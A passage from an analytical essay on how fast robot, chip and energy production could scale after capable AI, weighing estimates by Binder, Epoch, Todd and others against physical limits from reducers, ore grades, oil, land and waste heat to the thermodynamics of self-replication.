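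The figure for floor space depends heavily on the comparison with cars, because RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, at most a twelfth of what the calculation assumes. The staffing figure may be low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. But Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to use labour more efficiently. The world's manufacturers could manage to hire even 800,000 workers, though training them would take time.

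Most parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make billions of cameras a year and tens of billions of bearings, far more than robots would need. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's typical design needs six of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, so present output would be enough for

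3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, a second type, give the same limit, and strain wave reducers, a third, allow about a million humanoids a year. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would limit production to 1.25 million a year, and planetary roller screws to 1.5 million. These figures count only known supplies, so real output may be higher. But the calculation also allocates the entire world supply to robots, although other machines need the same parts. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and similar designs could triple the number of reducers per robot.

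Reducer makers work to tolerances of thousandths of a millimetre but don't need the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. They based that range on informed judgement rather than calculating it from the number of gear-cutting machines or how quickly manufacturers could supply more.

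The next table gives their conclusions for a surge in demand at the end of 2027. The last two columns show annual production rates at the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
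| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |

They think producing more than 15 million humanoids a year would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers. Their range for humanoids is lower than the one they got from the wartime cases because factories would spend much of 2028 adding capacity.

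These figures roughly agree with Binder's. If humanoid production grew at a steady rate from 200,000 a year to between 5 million and 10 million over three years, and kept growing at that rate for a fourth, factories would have built 13 million to 28 million robots by the end of it. Binder's figure for the fourth year is 20 million. He cites Epoch's work as a check that his early numbers are "not manifestly insane", and they pass that check. But his 20 million robots all work in the United States, while Epoch's estimate covers the whole world. To reach 20 million, the United States would need most of the world's output, or robots would already have to be speeding up their own production.

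### A billion robots from car plants

A much higher estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggests that converted car plants could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Like Shulman, he compares weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms. If conversion wastes half of that capacity and a robot weighs 80 kilograms, the plants could make

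135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd expects the robots to find buyers because they would be cheap. If costs fall by 20 per cent each time production doubles, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000. Spread over three years of continuous work, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour. He adds about the same amount for maintenance and expects the AI to become cheap within several years. He assumes the robots can replace workers, and says demand would be lower for clumsy ones.

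The wartime record makes five years look too short. Going from 16,000 robots a year to a billion is an increase of 62,500 times, so production would have to grow about ninefold every year for five years. The fastest case in Epoch's table grew by a factor of 4.65 a year. The increase would take more than seven years at that rate, and almost eleven at the rate American fighter plane production grew. Conversion can produce a sudden jump that a growth rate doesn't capture, since a converted car plant adds all its capacity at once, but only if the plant can get the parts it needs.

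A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the present supply. Epoch's most optimistic forecast is a thirtyfold increase in reducers by 2030. Carmakers cut gears in huge numbers and might adapt some of their machines, but Todd doesn't estimate how many of these machines could reach the necessary precision. He acknowledges that a single part, such as a sensor, might become the bottleneck, and asks people who know manufacturing for more information.

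One reader replied that the final assembly plant is very rarely the bottleneck. Car factories depend on several layers of suppliers in the surrounding region, and a storm or a shortage of memory chips can stop them. The reader also argued that robots are more like medical robots or the vacuum chambers in chip factories than like cars, that each one needs careful calibration, and that getting from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The point about suppliers fits Epoch's findings. The comparison with chip equipment seems exaggerated, because the reader prices such a chamber at $3 million, while Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

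Industrial growth would also require car plants to keep making vehicles. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, motor vehicles have more than three times their present share of output, since mines and building sites need trucks. Converting every car plant to make robots would create a shortage of vehicles.

Todd thinks growth would take much longer without the car plants, because going from 10,000 robots to a billion requires 17 annual doublings. He guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than past industries have grown. This is possible, but no precedent supports a particular number in that range. For the first three years after capable robots appear, Epoch's 5 million to 10 million humanoids a year is a better-supported upper estimate than Todd's billion.

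### Would chips hold up everything else?

Robots and data centres also need computer chips, and money may not speed up chip production as easily as it speeds up other industries. According to an article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), a chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars, which its owner must commit years before demand is certain. TSMC began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. The technology blogger manishklach reports waits of several years for these machines, as well as shortages of packaging and memory for AI chips.

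The forum post *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even very capable AI couldn't do much about this. It prices an EUV machine at about $300 million and says ASML ships about 65 a quarter. The shipment figure almost certainly covers lithography machines of every kind, so EUV machines are scarcer than the post implies.

The post's better argument concerns yield, the share of chips that work. A chip goes through thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, so engineers have to run real wafers through the factory to find out what causes defects. According to Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an advanced wafer takes about 90 days to pass through a factory. If each test had to wait for the previous result, engineers could run only four full tests a year, however intelligent they were. AI could learn more from each test and run many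 at once, and Binder assumes it could cut the 90 days to about 30. But he also includes slow yield improvement among the physical limits that AI can't eliminate.

Binder nevertheless doubts that chips would slow growth much, since industry could build extra factories to make up for the delays. In Part 3 he gave each industry its own construction time and added a wait for chip factories and other complex plants. The resulting growth rate was 0.68 a year, slightly higher than the 0.63 from one of his simpler calculations. This supports his view about an economy that is already growing quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about the first few years, because the calculation leaves out order backlogs and assumes that AI has already shortened every stage.

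The first few years are also when chip production would have to grow fastest. If chips followed the rest of electronics, their share of American output would have to rise almost sixfold during the transition to Binder's fastest-growing economy. Because a chip factory takes more than three years to build, manufacturers would have to order most of the new capacity in the first year to have it by the fourth. The United States imports many of its electronics, so the world's mix of industries is probably closer to that of the fastest-growing economy than the American figures suggest.

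Higher chip prices would also slow growth more than Binder now says. In his own calculation, described in the previous section, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by about two fifths. Growth would still be very fast, but that is a significant change, and in August 2026 Binder wrote that even a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly.

Another reply to the critics is that most machines don't need advanced chips. Many parts of the economy run on older types, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*, and a single car contains hundreds or even thousands of chips. Factories can make these older chips without EUV machines, so motors, sensors and power supplies could multiply even if ASML's output stayed the same. The Hoover Institution warns that these chips aren't just cheaper, older versions of advanced ones, so an advanced chip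 factory can't necessarily switch to making them. They would need new factories, but the equipment is easier to obtain.

The shortage of advanced chips would therefore mainly affect the AI that controls the robots, and its severity would depend on how much computing each robot needs. By Binder's central estimate, a server with eight AI chips can run about 30 robots around the clock, so 20 million robots would need roughly 5 million chips. The industry already sells millions of AI chips each year, and data centres could reassign many of the chips they have. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, which is within the uncertainty range Binder cites, the 20 million robots would need more than 500 million chips. The industry could hardly supply that many within four years, so chip production would limit the number of robots at work.

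Forecasts of chip production don't show a firm limit at this scale. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that new chip factories alone could bring the world's cumulative computing above 10^36 operations by 2034. But 10^36 operations would run a billion robots for about 32,000 years, at 10^15 operations a second for each robot. AI might also relieve the shortage of skilled people, if it could learn the work of experienced chip engineers.

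Suppliers are also responding to demand. ASML has announced plans to expand its capacity and TSMC has raised its planned investment, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's investor newsletter, *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. Long waits for machines are therefore partly due to backlogs, which new capacity can shorten, though ASML and its suppliers need years to add it. Capacity they order before robots become capable would contribute much more to the first doubling than capacity they order afterwards.

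## Energy, raw materials and heat

The growth rates in the last two sections assume that energy and metals stay about as easy to get as they are now, apart from a rough allowance for more expensive mining and fuel. If ores became poorer and energy harder to get, each new machine would take more work to build, which would lengthen the doubling time but let growth continue. Fixed limits, such as the amount of sunlight the Earth receives and the heat it can shed without warming up, hardly matter at first but eventually end growth. Rapid growth would reach these limits soon, because an industry that doubles every year uses about 1,000 times as much energy after ten years.

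### Energy payback

A power system's energy payback time is the time it needs to produce the energy that went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day pays back in ten days. If the owners of such panels put all the energy into making more panels, the stock grows at a rate

g = 1/T,

where T is the payback time. It doubles every 0.69T, or about seven days in this example. An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing any faster, even if everything else is free. If only half of the energy goes into new panels, because robots and factories need the rest, growth is half as fast.

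One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories couldn't replicate as fast as Davidson and Hadshar suggest. Present panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, which rules out doubling in less than about eight months. Another reader replied that no law of physics requires energy payback to take a year, since some plants, such as duckweed, double within a day or two on sunlight alone.

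In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder examines both claims. He begins with present technology and calculates a payback time for every industry, which is how long its equipment must run to make the amount of its own product needed to replace that equipment. For steel, this is the time a steelworks needs to make the steel that goes into another steelworks, including the steel its suppliers use. He assumes an emergency schedule and leaves out equipment that only people need. The table shows some of his results, converted to days.

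| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fastest growth of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

Binder concludes that energy limits growth more than any other sector, but with today's energy sources the margin is narrow. Electricity's payback time is only a day longer than that of machine tools, and even a 41-day payback would allow growth of 9 a year, far above the 1.15 possible for the whole economy. If energy were free, growth would rise only to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

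With solar power, energy is the sector that most limits growth. A payback time of 572 days limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the rest of the economy's needs reduce that to 0.48, which means doubling in about 17 months. Part of the increase from 30 days to 572 comes from the method of calculation. Each row counts only the industry's own product, so the first column includes the electricity used to build a power station but not the coal and gas. Once electricity replaces those fuels, all of that energy is counted. The payback time is also longer because a solar farm's equipment, which delivers energy over 25 years, must be built at the start, whereas a gas plant takes little to build and gets its fuel as it runs.

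### Storage and nuclear power

Solar-powered factories that run all night need storage as well as panels. Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.45 a year for solar power with four hours of batteries, which means doubling in 18 months, compared with 11 months for today's energy sources without depletion. The estimate assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. On that assumption, electricity demand rises by only 42 per cent.

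A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. A night lasts about 12 hours and cloudy weather can last for days, so with present technology the true rate must be below 0.45. In August 2026 Binder wrote that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Nuclear plants avoid the storage problem, but they also take more capital than fossil fuels, and Binder finds that growth is slower with them, even after allowing for fossil fuel depletion. Their long construction times would slow growth further. If the money for a reactor is tied up for an average of, say, three years before the reactor produces anything, and the economy grows at 0.5 a year, the multiplier e^(gτ) from the growth model means the reactor in effect costs 4.5 times as much. For a solar farm with a three-month wait, the multiplier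 is 1.13.

### How short could payback become?

To find the limit for better technology, Binder designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible. Most of the saving has to come from lighter equipment, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. Today's panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for decades. They wouldn't need to last that long in an economy where the stock of equipment doubles every few months.

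Binder's panel is a plastic film that lasts one year. Robots unroll it over the ground and fix it with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. With its staples, the film weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as a glass panel. It takes 4.08 megajoules per square metre to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so it pays back in

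4,080,000 / 40 = 102,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. A complete system takes longer, because it also needs cables, voltage converters, transmission lines and batteries. The next table expresses the energy cost of each part in days of the system's output, with extra panels to charge the batteries.

| Distance to the user | Panels | Cables, converters and lines | Storage | Total payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
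| 0 km | 1.6 days | 0.8 days | 1.9 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km | 1.8 days | 6.6 days | 2.0 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 2.3 days | 23.8 days | 2.2 days | 28.4 days |

Over long distances, most of the energy goes into making aluminium wire and steel towers. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the 1,000-kilometre system would recover the energy used to build it in 3.4 days.

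These times leave out the energy needed to build the factories. In an ordinary economy this hardly matters, because a smelter spreads its construction energy over decades of output. In an economy that grows at a rate g, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g old, so the cost falls on much less output. The payback time becomes

T = T₀ + Cg,

where T₀ is the payback time without factories and C measures how much energy the factories embody. Aluminium smelting contributes most to C. A smelting pot takes 2.6 million megajoules to build and turns out metal that embodies 62 million a year, so it needs 16 days to match its own energy cost. For the 1,000-kilometre system, T₀ is 10.4 days and C is 154 when time is in days. Since growth can't exceed 1/T, the fastest rate satisfies

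1/g = 10.4 + 154g,

which gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time that materials and factories take to make raises it to 16 days. If each link in the supply chain added a delay of 12 days, doubling would still take no more than about a month.

The design depends on parts that nobody has shown to last. Researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year. Binder assumes that the panels convert 25 per cent of sunlight, while the laboratory record for cells of this kind is 28 per cent and complete panels always perform worse. The AI model Claude helped design the system and sized the factories. But the conclusion can hold despite large errors. If every energy requirement were five times as high, the formula would give a doubling time of about six weeks. With the original energy requirements, replacing all the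 film and equipment each year would take only about 3 per cent of the system's output.

The objection therefore holds for present panels, and so for the first few doublings, but is unlikely to hold permanently. The short energy payback time doesn't mean industry as a whole could double in weeks, because Binder calculated only the limit set by energy. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but vehicles, robots and chips might not, because their supply chains are much longer.

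### Copper and the cost of poorer ore

Miners generally take the richest accessible ore first, which leaves ore with less metal per tonne. To produce a tonne of copper, machines have to dig up, haul and grind to powder at least 200 tonnes of rock at a grade of 0.5 per cent, and at least 400 tonnes at 0.25 per cent. The mill then separates out a concentrate of about 30 per cent copper, whatever the original grade, so the cost of smelting stays the same. Binder therefore assumes that the capital needed for mining and milling rises in inverse proportion to the grade. Poor ore can cost more than that to process, because its mineral grains are often smaller and need finer grinding.

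The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so an economy with twice as many buildings and machines would need about 800 million tonnes more. The table gives Binder's estimates of the grade of the last ore mined. The amounts of new copper and rock follow from his figures.

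| Size of the economy | New copper needed | Grade of the last ore mined | Rock per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 800 million tonnes | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | About 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 3,200 million tonnes | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 million tonnes | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

The last row probably understates the difficulty. Known copper resources are about 2,100 million tonnes, and estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5,000 to 6,000 million. A tenfold economy that used copper as we do now would need more than that. Its ore would also contain less than 0.2 per cent copper, the practical limit for present milling methods.

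The energy needed to extract copper may jump when its concentration in rock falls below about 0.1 per cent. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two forms, with little in between. In ore, copper forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can free by grinding and then float off in a froth. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and getting them out means breaking down the whole rock chemically, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Skinner's "mineralogical barrier" would also apply to nickel, zinc, tin, lead, silver and gold, but not to abundant metals such as iron and aluminium.

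The barrier probably wouldn't stop growth, mainly because aluminium can replace copper. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and Binder estimates that motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. The switch takes hardly any extra energy. By the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, a kilogram of copper takes 37 megajoules to produce, and the half-kilogram of aluminium that replaces it takes 38. Clay and many common rocks contain aluminium, so if the price of copper kept rising, most users would eventually switch.

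### Oil runs short first

Unlike metals, which stay in use, fuel is gone once burned. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly a third of the oil extracted so far went into making today's buildings and equipment, and the rest into driving, heating and other daily uses. He uses this estimate to compare the oil a larger economy would need with the oil that remains.

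| Fuel | Remaining | Needed for 2 times today's capital | Needed for 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,500 billion barrels | 700 to 1,000 billion | 2,500 to 3,500 billion |
| Natural gas | 790 trillion cubic metres | 75 trillion | 300 trillion |

With present technology, oil would last while the economy doubled but would run short before it reached five times its present size. If companies could extract another 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels from oil shale, fivefold growth would be just about possible, but each barrel would take three to five times as much capital as now. Gas would become scarce at eight to ten times the present size. Coal would not run short at any of these sizes, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate.

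At today's consumption of about 100 million barrels a day, the remaining oil would last 41 years, or about five if consumption doubled every year. Industry would therefore have to replace oil in the same few years that it was trying to build robots, power plants and chip factories. A reader pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes, explaining that he had meant only that present methods couldn't continue. The oil shortage is thus a reason to expect the slower, electrified growth rates early on, with a doubling time closer to two years than one.

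### Do other scarce materials matter?

Binder finds that poorer ores alone have very little effect on growth. He allows for two to three times as much mining capital for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about 1.5 times as much for iron and other ores. This lowers the growth rate from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year and adds about a week to the doubling time. The effect is small because, as Binder points out, mining is only about 1 per cent of output. He calculates a larger slowdown when mining and fuel both cost more, and most of that comes from oil and gas.

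An average like this can miss a material that is cheap now but has no good substitute. One reader of Binder's work calculated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at the present rate would cost more than the entire economy produces. The reader expected people to economise as prices rose, but noted that electronics need gold. The calculation shows how expensive metals could become beyond Skinner's barrier, but it is much less convincing as evidence of a limit on machines, because jewellery and investment take far more gold than electronics do, and existing gold is easy to melt down. Binder's solar film needs neither metal, since its electrical contacts are made of carbon, copper and a transparent oxide.

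Strong magnets that have to work at high temperatures need dysprosium. Miners obtain it mixed with other rare earths, so an industry might have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium it wanted. Ferrite magnets don't need dysprosium, but they store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors would have to be bigger. Some machines for making hydrogen require iridium, and the world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes of it a year, but a type of machine that doesn't need iridium already exists.

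Building enough solar film to supply 100 terawatts would take 310,000 tonnes of caesium, but known reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes. It would also take more iodine than present reserves contain, although seawater could provide more. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* suggests leaving out the caesium, and claims that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the world's land. But its figures imply that panels covering about 28 per cent of the land would use up the copper resources it lists. The system would need 884 million tonnes per 1,000 terawatts, and the listed resources are 1,500 million tonnes. Most of the copper in the system is in cables and converter windings, where aluminium could replace it. All these totals are for a single installation, so film that lasts a year would require nearly complete recycling.

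In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. A reader replied that for most of history, humans lived at the limit of what the land could feed. The modern record is better evidence about an industrial economy, but it comes from economies that took decades to double. In a faster expansion, engineers would have to make the same adjustments in a few years, and even a good substitute takes time to design into every motor and circuit board.

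### How many robots could the Earth power?

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit on the Earth. In *The Industrial Explosion*, they estimate that 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the planet. If robots used 5 per cent of that and each needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body, the Earth could power

10^16 / 100 = 10^14 robots,

or 100 trillion. The estimate requires machines as efficient as muscle and brain, and nothing for the factories, mines and smelters that support them.

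Binder assumes that a robot draws about 1 kilowatt, which cuts the number of robots to 10 trillion. By his figures, the robot's share of a data centre adds about 0.4 kilowatts. Supporting industry needs much more. The world now uses about 20 terawatts for roughly 3.5 billion workers, or 5.7 kilowatts each. A robot that works around the clock does the work of about four people, and if it needs as much supporting energy as they do, that comes to about 23 kilowatts. Adding the robot and its computing brings the total to about 24 kilowatts. The comparison is crude because today's total includes energy for homes and private cars, but an economy of steelworks and machine shops would use more energy per worker than ours does.

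The 5 per cent figure is also too generous. Panels that deliver 40 watts per square metre would need 250 million square kilometres to produce 10^16 watts, and the world has only about 150 million square kilometres of land. Binder estimates that covering all of it would produce 6 × 10^15 watts, or 6,000 terawatts. The next table shows how many robots the Earth could power on different assumptions.

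| Electricity supply | 100 watts per robot | 1 kilowatt per robot | 24 kilowatts, with supporting industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all sunlight | 100 trillion | 10 trillion | 420 billion |
| Panels on all land | 60 trillion | 6 trillion | 250 billion |
| Panels on a tenth of the land | 6 trillion | 600 billion | 25 billion |

Even 25 billion robots could do about 30 times as much work as all the people now employed. Davidson and Hadshar's figure is 4,000 times higher, which affects their forecast of how far growth would accelerate. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, which leaves room for 30 doublings, and growth speeds up every few doublings. Measured by energy, the economy starts at 20 terawatts. Solar panels on a tenth of the land would provide 600 terawatts, which is about five doublings away, and panels on all of it would provide enough for about eight. If industry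 first doubled in a year and its doubling time halved after every three doublings, as in the earlier example, it would still take six months to double when panels covered a tenth of the land. More efficient machines would allow further growth, but doubling times of days would have to come from new technology rather than from accumulated experience with the old.

### Waste heat

Fusion or nuclear power could get around the shortage of land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat has little effect on the world's temperature now. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that if energy use keeps growing tenfold each century, in 400 years it will exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the surface will be as hot as boiling water. An industry whose energy use doubled every year would grow by the same factor in about 13 years.

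Serious warming would start much earlier. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Six doublings of the present 20 terawatts, all from sources other than the Sun, would release

20 × 2^6 = 1,280 terawatts,

or about 1 per cent of the sunlight absorbed. To get rid of 1 per cent more heat, the planet has to warm. The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the temperature has to rise by a quarter of 1 per cent. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The warming is therefore

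255 × 0.01 / 4 ≈ 0.6 °C.

This warming excludes feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which would probably double or triple it. Three more doublings of energy use would bring the warming to about 5 °C even without feedbacks. Davidson and Hadshar write in *The Industrial Explosion* that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. That threshold is far too high, since energy use equal to the sunlight absorbed would add about 48 °C before feedbacks.

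Solar power adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but it adds some where dark panels cover bright ground. Suppose desert sand reflects 35 per cent of the light and panels reflect 10 per cent. At 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the panels absorb an extra 50 watts and deliver 40 watts of electricity. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 120 watts to deliver the same 40 watts. Panels on darker ground would add less heat, and people could offset some of the warming by making other surfaces more reflective.

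None of this would constrain the first few doublings. A government could also tolerate some warming, or move the most energy-intensive industries into space. If industry stays on the Earth, though, switching from nuclear power to sunlight allows only about two more doublings. Non-solar energy reaches 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight after six doublings, and there is no land left for more solar panels after about eight.

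## The fastest replicators and the farthest expansion

An industry that doubled every year would run out of land for solar panels in about eight years. Better machines might double much faster, and machines in space could keep multiplying after the Earth was full. Physics sets only loose limits on how fast a machine can copy itself, but a much stricter limit on how far the copies can spread, because nothing travels faster than light.

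### Why small things copy themselves faster

Picture a cube-shaped machine that takes in materials through its faces. A cube with sides of length L has a surface of 6L² and a volume of L³. If each square metre of surface admits J kilograms a second, and the machine has density ρ, it takes in its own mass in

ρL³ / (6L²J) = ρL/(6J) seconds.

A machine a tenth as wide therefore needs a tenth of the time. Everything inside it also travels a shorter distance. A small molecule drifts across a thousandth of a millimetre of water in about half a millisecond, but takes about 14 hours to drift across a centimetre. This is why large animals have blood vessels and factories have pipes and conveyor belts.

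Living things broadly fit the pattern. The table combines figures for cells, mostly from Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, with the estimates for animals in *The Industrial Explosion*.

| Organism or cell | Doubling time in good conditions |
|---|---|
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes |
| Fastest single-celled algae | A couple of hours |
| HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells | 17 hours |
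| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | 24 hours |
| Fruit flies | Days |
| Rats | About 6 weeks |

Size explains only part of this. A rat is about 70,000 times as wide as *E. coli* but takes only about 3,000 times as long to double, because its lungs, gut and blood vessels speed up the transport of materials through its body. The tuberculosis bacterium is about as small as *E. coli* but takes 72 times as long to double. Copying information also takes time. The fastest-dividing human cells spend about eight hours copying their DNA and roughly 15 more on the other stages of the cell cycle.

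Organisms can also double in less time than it takes to build one of them. *E. coli* needs about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, so it starts the next copy before it has finished the last. A fruit fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult, but a female lays hundreds of eggs. If a population grows by a factor of R in each generation of length G, its doubling time is

G / log₂R.

A population of replicators that grows a hundredfold in each 12-day generation doubles every 1.8 days on average. Similarly, mines that take three years to build could double in number every year if each generation increased their number eightfold.

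Small replicators lose some of their advantage when they pile up. Bacteria in the middle of a thick colony run short of food, so the colony grows mostly at its edge. Solar-powered machines have a similar problem, since those on top shade the ones underneath.

### What the comparison with organisms leaves out

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar based their eventual doubling time of days or weeks on flies and rats, because these animals have brains and so might resemble machines that can follow complicated instructions. One reader thought this doubling time was too long, because evolution had no reason to find the shortest one possible.

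Biology may not set a speed limit on replication, but it may also make replication look too easy. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes in a broth of sugar and protein fragments made by other organisms, which is much like von Neumann's reservoir of finished parts. Rats similarly depend on grain. Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on light, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. The fastest still double within hours, so a system can be both nearly self-sufficient and very fast.

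But the algae make only more algae, so even a population that doubled every two hours would get no closer to producing a lathe or a computer chip. Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that they can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances. They also work in water at mild temperatures, where nothing can smelt steel.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that tiny machines could multiply first and then, on instructions from an AI or by a built-in rule, stop and build larger ones. The idea is reasonable, since animals develop in roughly this way, with a fertilised egg dividing many times before its cells specialise. But the second step also takes time, about two decades in humans. Organisms are growing tissue in that step, so we can't use them to estimate how long such machines would need to build a steelworks.

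### Does physics set a minimum time?

A copy of a bacterium almost never turns back into the food it came from. The second law of thermodynamics says that a process this hard to reverse must increase the total entropy, or disorder, of the world, which usually means giving off heat. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used this to calculate the least heat that a replicator must release for each copy. In its general form, his result is

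Δs ≥ ln(g/δ).

Here g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a copy reverts to the exact materials it came from. Making one copy produces entropy Δs, which includes the entropy of the heat released.

To apply this to *E. coli*, England estimated how unlikely a cell is to fall apart. Its proteins contain about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, each of which would last about 600 years in water. The chance that all of them break within one 20-minute division is extremely small, so the minimum heat is large. He put it at about 85 units per bond, where a unit is the typical energy of a molecule's random motion. That figure includes an allowance for changes in the cell's internal order. The bacterium releases 220 units per bond, less than three times the minimum.

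England's 2013 published version used a lower estimate of how irreversible the process is. *Beware of the speed of E. coli replication* (Trafton, 2013) reports that, under this estimate, the bacterium releases about six times the minimum heat. Infection Control Today's *How quickly can bacterium grow* reports that bacteria could therefore grow dramatically faster without breaking the second law.

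England's formula hardly restricts speed, because the division time appears inside a logarithm. If *E. coli* divided every second instead of every 20 minutes, the minimum in the 2012 version would rise from about 85 units to 99, still less than half of what the cell releases now. Durability also raises the minimum. England calculated that a self-copying DNA molecule would have to release more than twice as much heat as an RNA molecule that doubled equally fast, because DNA lasts millions of times longer. The reaction doesn't supply that much heat, so he concluded that only the RNA version was possible.

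The mathematician David Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's general relation from different assumptions and thought it could support his discussion of biology. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general relation but denies that it connects growth with decay. Anything that speeds up a chemical reaction also speeds up its exact reverse. In the simplest case, a replicator can be unmade by this reverse reaction only with the help of a second replicator, so the risk to each one rises with the population, whereas England's model requires that risk to stay constant.

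Real replicators usually decay into waste instead of reversing the reaction that copied them, so no law links the rates of copying and decay. For example, RNA left in water breaks down at one link in about four years, while the reverse of its copying reaction can remove a link in a minute if enough of the by-product is present. Kolchinsky also put the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about one in 2,000 per generation, into England's formula. The minimum fell to 7.6 units for the whole cell, less than the energy from a single molecule of its fuel, ATP. The cell exceeds that minimum by a factor of tens of billions, so the bound is not useful for working out how fast bacteria can grow.

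Cooling is a more practical limit for dense populations of fast replicators, although a single one can easily shed its heat. By England's figures, each division of *E. coli* releases about 1.5 billionths of a joule. A litre of broth with a trillion cells that divide every 20 minutes gives off a little over a watt. If they divided every second, they would give off 1,500 watts and bring the broth to a boil in about three minutes.

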